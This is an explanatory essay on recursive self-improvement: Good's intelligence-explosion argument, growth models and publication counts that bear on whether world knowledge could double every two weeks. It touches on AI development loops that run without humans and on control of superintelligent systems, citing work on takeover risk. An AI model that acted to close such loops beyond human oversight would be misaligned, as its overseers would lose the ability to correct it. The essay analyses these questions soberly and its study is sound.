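# Recursive self-improvement and a world knowledge base that doubles every two weeks: requirements, limits and consequences

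## The scenario and the ideas behind it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research even better. The idea dates from the 1960s. Many who write about it hope or fear that it could cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid and self-sustaining rise in what AI systems can do. In a more specific scenario, self-improving AI makes the world knowledge base, meaning everything that humans and machines have found out and recorded, double every two weeks. This rate is a supposition to test, not an established forecast. Over 52 weeks, the knowledge base would double 26 times and grow by a factor of about 67 million.

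The scenario claims that AI systems repeatedly improve AI systems, and that the improved systems then expand the world's stock of findings at a fixed and very high rate. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. Suppose that a laboratory's models found ways to halve the cost of training their successors every few weeks. The successors would be cheap and very good at training AI, but nobody would yet know anything new about the long-term effects of a drug. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that no amount of intelligence can observe decades of a drug's use ahead of time. The company also expects that systems able to automate AI research would have skills that carry over to the rest of science, which is a reason to expect faster discovery but does not establish how fast it would be.

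The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined a self-amplifying capacity as one whose growth brings at least a proportionate growth in the ability to create systems that have it. Programming ability might be such a capacity. Most of the capacities that people care about, including the capacity to do science, may not be self-amplifying, and those would grow explosively only to the extent that they rise with one that is. Whether they do is an empirical question for each capacity, and Chalmers thought the link more plausible for science than for happiness. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, such as finding ways to train AI more efficiently, from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy. It points out that the loop could run fast on narrow capabilities alone, with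 little effect outside the laboratory.

Knowledge could also grow faster without RSI. Many cheap copies of an AI system that never improved could speed up research, which is one reason Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, distinguished the intelligence explosion from a general speed-up of technology.

### Good's argument

The classic case for an intelligence explosion comes from Irving John Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for it:

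1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many later quotations omit this condition, though *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) includes it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

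The definition and the second step are hard to dispute. The third step is plausible for the first machine in the series, because humans designed that machine and a better designer than any human should be able to improve on it. This argument still has a gap, because Good compared the machine with any single person, whereas large organisations build modern AI systems. A machine that outdoes each member of such an organisation need not outdo all of them together, though many copies of it might.

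The fourth step depends on each machine in the series being able to design a better one without needing more labour, time or computing power than the machine before it. Good did not prove this. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the machines may keep getting better without ever producing an explosion.

Chalmers made this premise explicit. He distinguished AI of at least human level, AI+ that exceeds the most intelligent human, and AI++ that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argued that AI would lead to AI+, and AI+ to AI++, unless disaster, unwillingness or deliberate prevention intervened. Good's reasoning supports the step from AI+ to AI++. It depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought this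 thesis was the most promising target for opponents. Intelligence may have a ceiling, more intelligent systems may not be better designers, or returns may diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. Even if that series continued forever, its gains would compound to only about 21%. However, the thesis need not hold forever, because a hundred or so successful steps could be enough to reach superintelligence.

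Yudkowsky treated recursive self-improvement as an open question about the returns on using intelligence to produce more intelligence, and he set out rival cases. The pessimistic case is that most interesting problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each further unit of performance, so an AI system working to improve itself would soon gain almost nothing from the effort. The optimistic case is that human evolution did not need exponentially more selection to produce each large gain in thinking ability. Humans have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, while an AI system could do the equivalent. Neither case is strong. Yudkowsky himself called his short version of the evolutionary argument oversimplified, and natural selection is a poor guide to what engineers can do.

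Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find in nearly every field, and that those who predict an exception for AI carry the burden of proof. That seems right as a starting position, but it doesn't establish how large the exception would have to be. Economists now express Good's missing premise as the returns parameter, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

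### Once round the loop

In a present-day laboratory, the process that Good imagined is a cycle of fairly ordinary work. A researcher suspects, for example, that a different mix of training data would make the next model better at mathematics, and someone writes the code to try it. The researchers experiment on a small model first, because a full-sized trial would cost too much, and judge whether the result is real and likely to hold at a larger scale. Ideas that survive go into a training run, which uses a great many specialised chips. The laboratory then tests the trained model for ability and safety. If the model passes, the staff begin to use it for the next round of ideas, code and experiments.

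By mid-2026, AI systems had taken over a large part of this cycle, at least according to the laboratories themselves. Anthropic says its models write most of the company's code and run experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. People still decided which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the self-improvement loop can run through many AI agents, people, automated tests and machines, provided that each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for further improvement. It doesn't require a program that rewrites its own code, although the phrase "self-improvement" tends to suggest one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists different routes the loop can take: AI that designs better chips, AI that makes training the next model cheaper or more effective, and AI that adjusts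 its own weights (the numbers set during training) or the software around it.

"Closing the loop" is Anthropic's phrase for the stage at which AI agents design and train their successors themselves. Dean W. Ball, who works for OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, offers useful terms for the difference between that stage and AI assistance in a November 2026 post on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Weak recursion is when a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, or railways carried the materials for further railways. Strong recursion is when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. Ball writes that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened. Humans do not qualify because they pass on knowledge to their children but do not design their children's brains.

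Ball made his case in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. He took it as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion, because the measured gains were on well-specified tasks and people probably did much of the specifying. He also used the distinction to argue against bans on using AI to improve AI. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* that OpenAI hired Ball to lead a new policy team, although he states that the post gives only his own views.

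The distinction matters for speed because people are slow. If they still do a tenth of the work in each round at their old pace, and the rest has to wait for them, the round can't become more than ten times faster, however much the other nine tenths speed up. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic had already run into it when models wrote more code and human review became a bottleneck. Closing the loop would remove that limit and let research effort grow with the supply of computing power instead of the supply of researchers.

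It would not guarantee acceleration, however. Cunningham and colleagues show that even fully automated research slows down if the difficulty of finding ideas rises fast enough or if another input runs short. Ball accepts that even weak recursion could soon raise AI capabilities faster than ever before.

Authors also differ in how broadly they define RSI. Ord includes everything from cases where humans do almost all the work to cases where they do none, whereas Anthropic reserves the term for AI that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. RSI could therefore have begun by Ord's definition but not by Anthropic's.

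### Exponential, superexponential and singular growth

A quantity's doubling time stays the same under exponential growth and keeps shrinking under superexponential growth. Singular growth is superexponential growth so fast that the quantity would reach infinity at a finite date if nothing stopped it. For each type of growth, the table starts with a doubling that takes two weeks and gives the week in which later doublings are complete. The rules in the column headings are illustrations, not estimates.

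| Doublings completed | Size (start = 1) | Exponential: every doubling takes 2 weeks | Superexponential, not singular: doubling number *n* takes 2/*n* weeks | Singular: each doubling takes half as long as the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 5.9 | just under 4 |
| 26 | about 67 million | 52 | 7.7 | just under 4 |

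In the singular column, infinitely many doublings fit into the first four weeks. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published this toy model in 1985, with years in place of weeks. In his model, AI researchers run on computers and double the speed of computers in two years. The faster researchers need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on to a limit after four years. In the superexponential column, the doublings also come faster and faster, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper bound, so the quantity is finite at every date.

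The usual mathematical model leaves out growth that is faster than exponential but not singular. It sets the rate of improvement of an AI system's capability *A* at d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*p*</sup>, where *k* and *p* are constants. Growth is slower than exponential if *p* is below 1, exponential if *p* is exactly 1, and singular if *p* is above 1 by any margin. Ord shows that other equations, such as a rate proportional to *A* log *A*, do produce the missing case. It becomes the normal form of superexponential growth once the model includes the generation time, which is the time one cycle of self-improvement takes, because growth can be singular only if that time shrinks towards zero.

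Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. If a model has a singularity at some date, the model must fail before then. This caveat applies to Cunningham and colleagues, who define an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, a far stricter definition than the common one.

A fixed two-week doubling time means exponential growth, which is an odd fit for the theory of recursive self-improvement that is supposed to explain it. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, the self-improvement loop alone produces steady exponential growth only if a 1% rise in the level of the technology raises the rate of new improvements by exactly 1%. The doubling time lengthens if the rate rises by less than that and shrinks if it rises by more. Most writers on the intelligence explosion have assumed that it shrinks. Thorstad cites a model by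 the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

This leaves two readings of the scenario. Knowledge may double every two weeks only briefly, as its growth speeds up or slows down. Or the doubling time may stay at two weeks because some obstacle stops the rounds from getting any shorter and each round multiplies knowledge by the same factor. On either reading, much depends on how long this rate lasts, because a single doubling takes two weeks, while a thousandfold increase takes 20 weeks of uninterrupted doubling.

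### What would have to be true

The scenario requires several conditions to hold at once. Each improvement in AI must add enough research ability to find the next, harder one. Each round of the loop must also be short, because a six-month round would have to multiply knowledge about 8,000-fold to average a doubling every two weeks. Short rounds full of experiments use a great deal of computing power, and the chip factories and power stations needed for this take people years to build.

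A laboratory could meet all those conditions and still have only a very capable AI system. To add to the world's knowledge of diseases, materials or the climate, the system needs access to the physical world through instruments, experiments and trials, which take time. People or other machines must also check its results as fast as they arrive. Otherwise, the number of claims doubles every two weeks, but nobody can tell how many of them count as knowledge.

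## What doubling figures for knowledge and the economy measure

Published doubling times for human knowledge run from 12 hours to several decades. They differ in large part because people counted different things, such as scientific papers or bytes on disks. The shortest figures may not be based on any count. The best-known derivation of a doubling time of about two weeks is for the size of the world economy, and it doesn't rely on recursive self-improvement.

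### Fuller's curve and the 12-hour claim

Many popular claims about how fast knowledge doubles go back to Buckminster Fuller, the American inventor who popularized the geodesic dome. According to *Ask Dr. Tech*, a column in The Daily Barometer, Fuller worked from a history of scientific and technical milestones and counted everything from the first stone tools to the year 1 as one unit of knowledge. The first doubling after that took about 1,500 years, the next took 250 and the third took 150, which made eight units by about 1900. The column traces this estimate to Fuller's *Critical Path*, whose appendix contains the kind of list such a count would need, a chronology of scientific discoveries and artifacts.

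A count of milestones depends heavily on who draws up the list. One historian might count the steam engine once, while another counts each major improvement to it. Three doublings in nineteen centuries are also a weak basis for predicting a fourth. According to the column, people other than Fuller extended his curve to a doubling every year by 2000. That rate does not follow from the sequence of 1,500, 250 and 150 years.

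The retellings also differ from one another. *Knowledge Doubling Every 12 Months, Soon to be Every 12 Hours* (2014) is a text from the website IndustryTap that the futurist Gerd Leonhard reposted. It credits Fuller with finding that knowledge doubled about once a century until 1900 and every 25 years by the end of the Second World War. It adds that human knowledge now doubles every 13 months on average, far faster than any count of publications supports. It also credits IBM with predicting that the "internet of things" will shorten this to 12 hours.

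That prediction probably comes from IBM's *The toxic terabyte* (2006), a brochure for data-storage services. It projects that within four years the world's "information base", meaning the global stock of digital data, will double in size every 11 hours. IBM gave no source or calculation for this figure, and the brochure is mostly about the cost of keeping e-mails and files that nobody needs. Its other figures show much slower growth. Business e-mail was growing by 25–30% a year, which means doubling in about three years, and the data of one bank with storage problems took at least a year to double.

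Five years later, EMC (2011), a storage company, announced that a study it had sponsored from the research firm IDC had found that the world's information was more than doubling every two years, with 1.8 zettabytes (1.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> bytes) created and copied in 2011. Doubling every two years is about 1,600 times slower than doubling every 11 hours. The 12-hour version could not have lasted, because the 730 doublings in a year would multiply the starting amount by a number with 220 digits, while the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

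Similar predictions have circulated among teachers and on the internet. *Knowledge Doubling Time & Singularity?* includes a claim from a 1992 conference on teacher education that knowledge would double every 73 days by 2020. BuildingGreen's *We are living in exponential times* (2008) quotes the video *Shift Happens*, which said that technical information was doubling every two years and would double every 72 hours by 2010. None of these claims gives a doubling time of two weeks, and no study appears to have derived that figure for knowledge.

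### Counting publications

Derek de Solla Price pioneered the measurement of scientific growth in the 1950s and 1960s. In his counts, the number of scientific journals doubled about every 30 years between 1650 and 1750 and about every 15 years after that. The economist Robin Hanson draws on these counts in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998).

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, made a much larger count by combining four databases of scientific literature, the longest of which had usable data from 1670 to 2018. They fitted growth curves to the cumulative number of publications. A single exponential curve gives growth of 4.10% a year and a doubling time of 17.3 years. Separate curves for four periods fit better, and give doubling times of 24.5 years until the end of the Napoleonic wars, 12.6 years for most of the nineteenth century,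 18.7 years from 1881 to 1952, and 14.0 years since then.

These figures show fast growth but no steady acceleration, because the literature grew faster in the mid-nineteenth century than it has since 1952. They also show no sign of the levelling off that Price had expected, as an exponential curve fitted the combined literature better than an S-shaped one.

The result still depends on the counting method. An earlier study with the same main title, Bornmann and Mutz's *Growth rates of modern science* (2014), found growth of only 2.96% a year in the Web of Science database between 1980 and 2012, a doubling in about 24 years. It also counted the older works that recent papers cite, by year of publication. In one version, this count grew by 9.35% a year from about 1929 to 2002, a doubling in 7.8 years. This probably overstates growth, because papers that nobody cites any more drop out of the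 count, and older papers have had longer to be forgotten. The count also falls by about a quarter a year after 2002, presumably because researchers had not yet had time to cite the newest work. All three doubling times are between about 8 and 24 years.

Bornmann and colleagues favour the explanation that the literature grew because there were more researchers, rather than because each became more productive. They cite a study of over 40,000 scientists by Fanelli and Larivière, who found no overall rise in publication rates after adjusting for co-authorship. For the number of papers to double every two weeks, either the number of researchers, human or artificial, would have to double at that rate, or each researcher would have to speed up in a way that the historical record doesn't show.

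### From stored data to understanding

Stored data are easier to double than anything else a doubling figure might count, because a copy takes up as many bytes as the original. Anyone with enough disks could double the world's data without learning anything. Doubling the number of publications is harder, but the new documents may repeat one another. Researchers can split one result into several short papers, and AI systems can now write papers in bulk whether or not they have found anything. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether an increase in numbers means more "actionable knowledge".

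A better measure would count only findings that add something new. Nobody has a good way to do this on a large scale, because someone has to decide which findings are different enough. In Hanson's summary of Price's counts, the number of "important" discoveries doubled every 20 years while the number of journals doubled every 15. Over 60 years, that means 16 times as many journals but only 8 times as many important discoveries, or half as many per journal. If the same relation held in the scenario, important findings could double every two weeks only if publications doubled every ten and a half days. There is no particular reason to expect AI-driven research to keep to this ratio, and Price's idea of importance was a matter of judgement.

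By the growth of knowledge, most people probably mean growth in usable understanding, the ability to do things like cure a disease, build a better battery or predict a flood. Usable understanding has no natural unit, so it is hard to say what doubling it would mean. Economists measure something related, total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. It rises when people find better ways of doing things, although it also reflects how well firms and governments work.

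*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence, across countries and time periods, that productivity grows by steps of roughly constant size, rather than exponentially as theories of growth normally assume. Going from 2 to 4 then takes twice as long as going from 1 to 2, and going from 4 to 8 takes twice as long again. If this working paper is right, the scientific literature has grown exponentially while productivity has risen by roughly constant amounts. Most papers could still be useful in that case, but a doubling of papers would be poor evidence for a doubling of what people can do.

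### The arithmetic of a two-week doubling

A quantity that doubles every 14 days grows by about 5.1% a day. The scientific literature has grown by roughly that much per year since 1952. The table shows how much faster some measured quantities would have to grow to double every 14 days.

| What the figure counts | Measured doubling time | Speed-up needed for a two-week doubling |
|---|---|---|
| "Important" discoveries, from Price's counts in Hanson | 20 years | about 520 times |
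| All publications, 1670–2018, from Bornmann and colleagues | 17.3 years | about 450 times |
| Publications since 1952, from Bornmann and colleagues | 14.0 years | about 365 times |
| Data created and copied, from EMC | under 2 years | up to about 50 times |

Microsoft Academic, one of the publication databases that Bornmann and colleagues used, held about 212 million records in early 2019. If that number doubled every two weeks, the database would add 212 million records in the first two weeks, or about 15 million a day. After a year, it would hold around 1.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> documents, well over a million for every person alive. At any time, half of them would be less than two weeks old. People could read only a tiny fraction of these documents, so machines would have to do nearly all the reading as well as the writing.

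Growth in stored data would also hit a physical limit within a few years. Assuming the world now stores about 200 zettabytes, or 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> bits, the number of bits would have to double about 86 times to equal the number of atoms in the Earth, which is about 1.3 × 10<sup>50</sup>. That would take 172 weeks, or 3.3 years. Even if the true starting figure were a thousand times larger, the date would come only 20 weeks sooner.

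Long before then, the world would run out of disks and the electricity to power them, so a two-week doubling of stored data could last only briefly. Understanding depends less on storage, because a good theory often takes up less room than the observations it explains. Newton's laws fit on a page and replace whole volumes of planetary tables. But a 67-million-fold increase in understanding in a year is difficult even to define.

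### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson reached a two-week figure by a different method. *A note on historical economic growth* describes his paper as the main attempt known to the note's author to ask whether the world economy could move to a still faster mode of growth. His data are estimates of world product, the market value of everything the world produces, over two million years. No records of output exist for most of that time, so the economic historian Brad De Long had estimated it from population, on the grounds that consumption per head stayed roughly constant until the last few centuries. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with newer ones, which start from about 10,000 people two million years ago, and this gave him a series of 54 data points.

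He then described this history as a sequence of growth modes he called hunting, farming and industry, each with its own fixed doubling time. For comparison, he added an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. The formula that joins an old mode *x* to a new mode *y* is (*x*<sup>*a*</sup> + *y*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>1/*a*</sup>, where a larger *a* makes the change more abrupt. If *a* is 1, the two modes add up. In the best fit, *a* is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry, so the Industrial Revolution was by far the more gradual change.

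Hanson supposed that the next transition would speed up growth by the same factor as an earlier one. The table gives the results, with the speed-ups rounded.

| Transition | Doubling time before | Doubling time after | Speed-up | Next doubling time if industry speeds up by the same factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | 34 million years | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
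| Hunting to farming | 224,000 years | 909 years | about 250 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to industry | 909 years | 6.3 years | about 140 times | 2.3 weeks |

The last column comes from a single calculation, which divides a doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by about 250 to get 1.3 weeks. Hanson called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

His popular account, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives speed-ups of 60 to 250 times and concludes that an economy that now doubles every 15 years would soon double in "a week to a month". These figures are inconsistent, because dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives a doubling time of 3 to 13 weeks. The published range is closer to the 1.3 to 5.5 weeks obtained from the 6.3-year doubling time in the earlier paper.

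Even the fast version would begin gradually. The paper's illustration assumes a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and a transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution. In the first year that the change is noticeable, the growth rate is only 6% higher than before, rising for example from 4% to about 4.2%. Within six years, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

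Hanson argues that no single sector is large enough to speed up everything else, but that human labour might be, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. If machines could do most mental tasks as well as people, firms could make new workers in far less time than it takes to raise and educate a person. He states that this forecast does not depend on how quickly machine intelligence improves, so Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, is not part of the argument. Such an economy could double by having twice as many machine workers do the same things, provided that factories could copy themselves at the same pace. World product would then double every two weeks while knowledge grew much more slowly.

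The number of scientific journals was already doubling about every 15 years in 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. Hanson takes this as a weak sign that a new way of creating and spreading knowledge drove the industrial mode, and that it existed on a small scale long before it changed the whole economy. By the same reasoning, some small part of today's economy might already be growing at the pace of the next mode. The fastest candidate he offered was computer hardware, whose doubling time of one to two years is 26 to 52 times as long as two weeks.

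### How much the past can support

The three similar estimates are not independent measurements, because they all start from the same doubling time for industry, 6.3 years. That figure comes from the fitted curve, and world product has never sustained such a rate. Hanson explained the gap by saying that the world was still in the middle of a long transition, with the industrial mode due to overtake the old one in 2020. In his formula, the growth rate at that point is the average of the two modes' rates, so world product should by then have been doubling about every 12.5 years. David Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that world product actually took from 2000 to 2019 to double.

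If the industrial economy's true doubling time is 19 years, the last speed-up was only by a factor of about 48. Hanson's method then gives a next doubling time of 4 to 21 weeks. This would still be astonishing, but the estimates would no longer agree on roughly two weeks.

Hanson's paper also fits the data with a plain sum of four exponential terms, which gives a much wider range of next doubling times, about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. This model fits almost as well as the one he preferred, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. He preferred the other model because one of the four terms in the sum, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious historical meaning. However, when he fitted both models only to data up to 1900, the plain sum predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while the preferred model predicted 22-fold. The preferred model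 still gave nearly the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years, from the shorter series, and its main error was the date of the transition.

Hanson's estimate also changed as he revised his work. In a June 1998 message in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) put the next doubling time between one month and four years. By May 2000 he described it as "perhaps as short as two weeks". In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson (2000) was more cautious, writing that the evidence "weakly suggests" a growth mode with a doubling time in days.

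Only two of the transitions involve economies, and Hanson accepts that brain size is not directly comparable with world product. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he observes that the causes of past changes in growth rates are few enough to count on one hand. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he also calls the information on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor", although he thinks that archaeological evidence of a gradual change in human behaviour supports his model. In the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a commenter, apparently Roodman, doubts that sophisticated mathematics adds much insight when the data are so bad, and points out that almost any curve will fit if the modeller can attribute every deviation to error. Hanson's small average errors are therefore weaker evidence for separate growth modes than they seem.

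Roodman fits a single smooth curve to economic history. In its simplest form, each doubling of world product raises the growth rate by about 46%. On a suitable graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are small deviations from this trend. If he is right, there are no separate growth modes, and so no typical jump between them to extrapolate. The curve reaches infinity at a finite date, with a median estimate of 2047. World product would double in two weeks only once on the way. In the equation without random shocks, that doubling would start about six weeks before world product reaches infinity, and the next would take less than ten days.

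Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the steady growth of the last two centuries suggests, not as a forecast that output will become infinite. He thinks the economy could collapse as well as accelerate. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of the same type to world population and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. By the time of Roodman's paper, population growth had slowed to about 1% a year, which is a good reason to be cautious about such curves.

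Neither of these models shows that faster growth is impossible. Roodman points out that standard economic models produce steady growth only when the modeller assumes it. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* similarly argues that about 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out a future acceleration. But that argument concerns growth of around 30% a year, which critics already consider far outside anything observed. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years, nearly 70 times as long as two weeks, so an argument that such growth is possible is not enough to support a two-week doubling.

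If Hanson's pattern held, it would also suggest that a two-week mode would be short. In his preferred fit, the hunting economy doubled about 9 times before farming replaced it, and farming doubled 7 to 8 times before industry replaced it. The growth of brains lasted about 16 doublings. At two weeks each, the same numbers of doublings would take 15 to 32 weeks.

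## When AI research by AI speeds itself up

Hanson's forecast of a two-week doubling requires machines that firms can copy, but the machines need not improve. A self-improving loop might reach the same speed if each advance in AI brings the next one sooner. Better AI adds to AI research effort, but the easy improvements also run out. The loop speeds up only if effort grows fast enough to offset this. Economists have a standard equation for this balance, and since 2025 several groups have tried to put numbers into it.

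### The growth equation

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do with it, and let *E* be the research effort that goes into improving it. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI, efficiency improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*<sup>1−β</sup> · *E*<sup>λ</sup>

The constant *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and λ how much extra researchers working in parallel add to progress.

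Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, *c* · *A*<sup>−β</sup> · *E*<sup>λ</sup>. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless effort rises. Doubling effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, because people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work.

At present, effort grows when laboratories hire people and buy chips. Suppose instead that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *E* with *A* makes the growth rate *c* · *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. This rate rises with every improvement if λ is larger than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal. The returns parameter *r* is the ratio λ/β.

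This ratio is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If software and effort both grow at steady rates, the growing difficulty of finding ideas must cancel the growth in effort, so β times the growth rate of *A* equals λ times the growth rate of *E*. Software then grows λ/β times as fast as effort. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* while humans still do the work, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown.

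*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research non-profit Forethought, describes a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. This corresponds to an *r* of about 0.6. If each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, *r* is exactly 1 and every doubling lasts two months. If the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, *r* is about 1.7 and they last 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Infinitely many such doublings fit into the first eight months.

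Ideas get harder to find in every version of the model. This rules out acceleration only if the difficulty rises faster than the supply of AI researchers.

### Reaching two weeks and staying there

The table is an illustration, not an estimate. It assumes that software efficiency is doubling every 120 days at the moment AI takes over all the research, and that λ is 1. The doubling time at any moment is how long a doubling would take if the growth rate stayed the same from then on.

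| *r* | Doubling time after one year | Time until it reaches 14 days | Gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 183 days | never | – |
| 1 | 120 days | never | – |
| 1.2 | 78 days | about 2.5 years | about 400,000 times |
| 2 | growth has become infinite, after 346 days | about 10 months | about 73 times |

For the doubling time to fall from 120 days to 14, the growth rate has to rise by a factor of about 8.6. If λ is 1, the growth rate rises in proportion to *A*<sup>1−1/*r*</sup>, so efficiency has to grow by a factor of 8.6<sup>6</sup> (about 400,000) if *r* is 1.2, but only 8.6<sup>2</sup> (about 74) if *r* is 2. The required gain is therefore very sensitive to *r* when *r* is just above 1. Lowering λ to 0.6 while keeping *r* at 1.2 raises the required gain to a factor of about two billion, and the change then takes more than four years.

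Under these assumptions, a two-week doubling time also lasts only briefly. The doubling time falls by a constant amount each day, about 0.12 days if *r* is 1.2 and 0.35 days if *r* is 2. It falls from 15 days to 13 in about 17 days if *r* is 1.2 and about 6 days if *r* is 2, so efficiency doubles roughly once or less in that time. The equation gives infinite efficiency, and can no longer hold, four months after the doubling time reaches two weeks if *r* is 1.2, or six weeks after if *r* is 2.

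Once the doubling time reached two weeks, it would stay there only if *r* were exactly 1 from then on, or if something other than the loop set the pace. Forethought considers an *r* of exactly 1 implausible as a coincidence, but suggests that people might hold progress there. They could put up barriers whenever AI advanced alarmingly fast and remove them when it seemed slow, as governments did with restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic. They could also adopt steady growth as a policy. Either way, it is hard to see why anyone with that much control would choose a doubling every two weeks.

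Limits on how much research can be done in parallel could also hold the pace steady. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects that the standard equation sets no limit on how much a large enough workforce can do at once. In his example, no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, build and test improvements over several rounds. He therefore adds a second input, "parallelization technology", which is the means of dividing research into different useful tasks, coordinating them and combining the results. The scarcer input, whether this technology or the supply of researchers, limits progress.

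If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual conclusions about *r* hold. If it lags somewhat, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate only once. The doubling time would then stay constant even if *r* were well above 1, although the argument gives no reason to expect it to be two weeks.

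AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and need no training. Trammell accepts that this could greatly increase how many can usefully work together. But copies share their blind spots. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have done. He proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find the size at which extra agents mostly repeat work. Without such experiments, the λ in the equation is little better than a guess for workforces of millions.

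### What the history of software implies

Forethought's report collects estimates of *r* for several kinds of software and hardware. Most of the software estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and measure effort by the number of researchers.

| Field | Estimated *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
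| Image recognition, training efficiency | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in the use of data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
| Graphics processors, 2006–2022 | about 5 |
| Computing hardware over the longer run | about 7 |

The estimate for image recognition is based on the best data, but its range is 0.8 to 2.4, which spans the threshold. The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. It is a typical improvement of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

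All of these fields advanced while computers were getting faster, so some of the progress the estimates attribute to researchers may be due to hardware. Forethought first puts *r* for AI software at about 1 to 4, after allowing for gains in models' capabilities as well as their efficiency. It then lowers this to about 0.5 to 2 if the stock of chips stays fixed.

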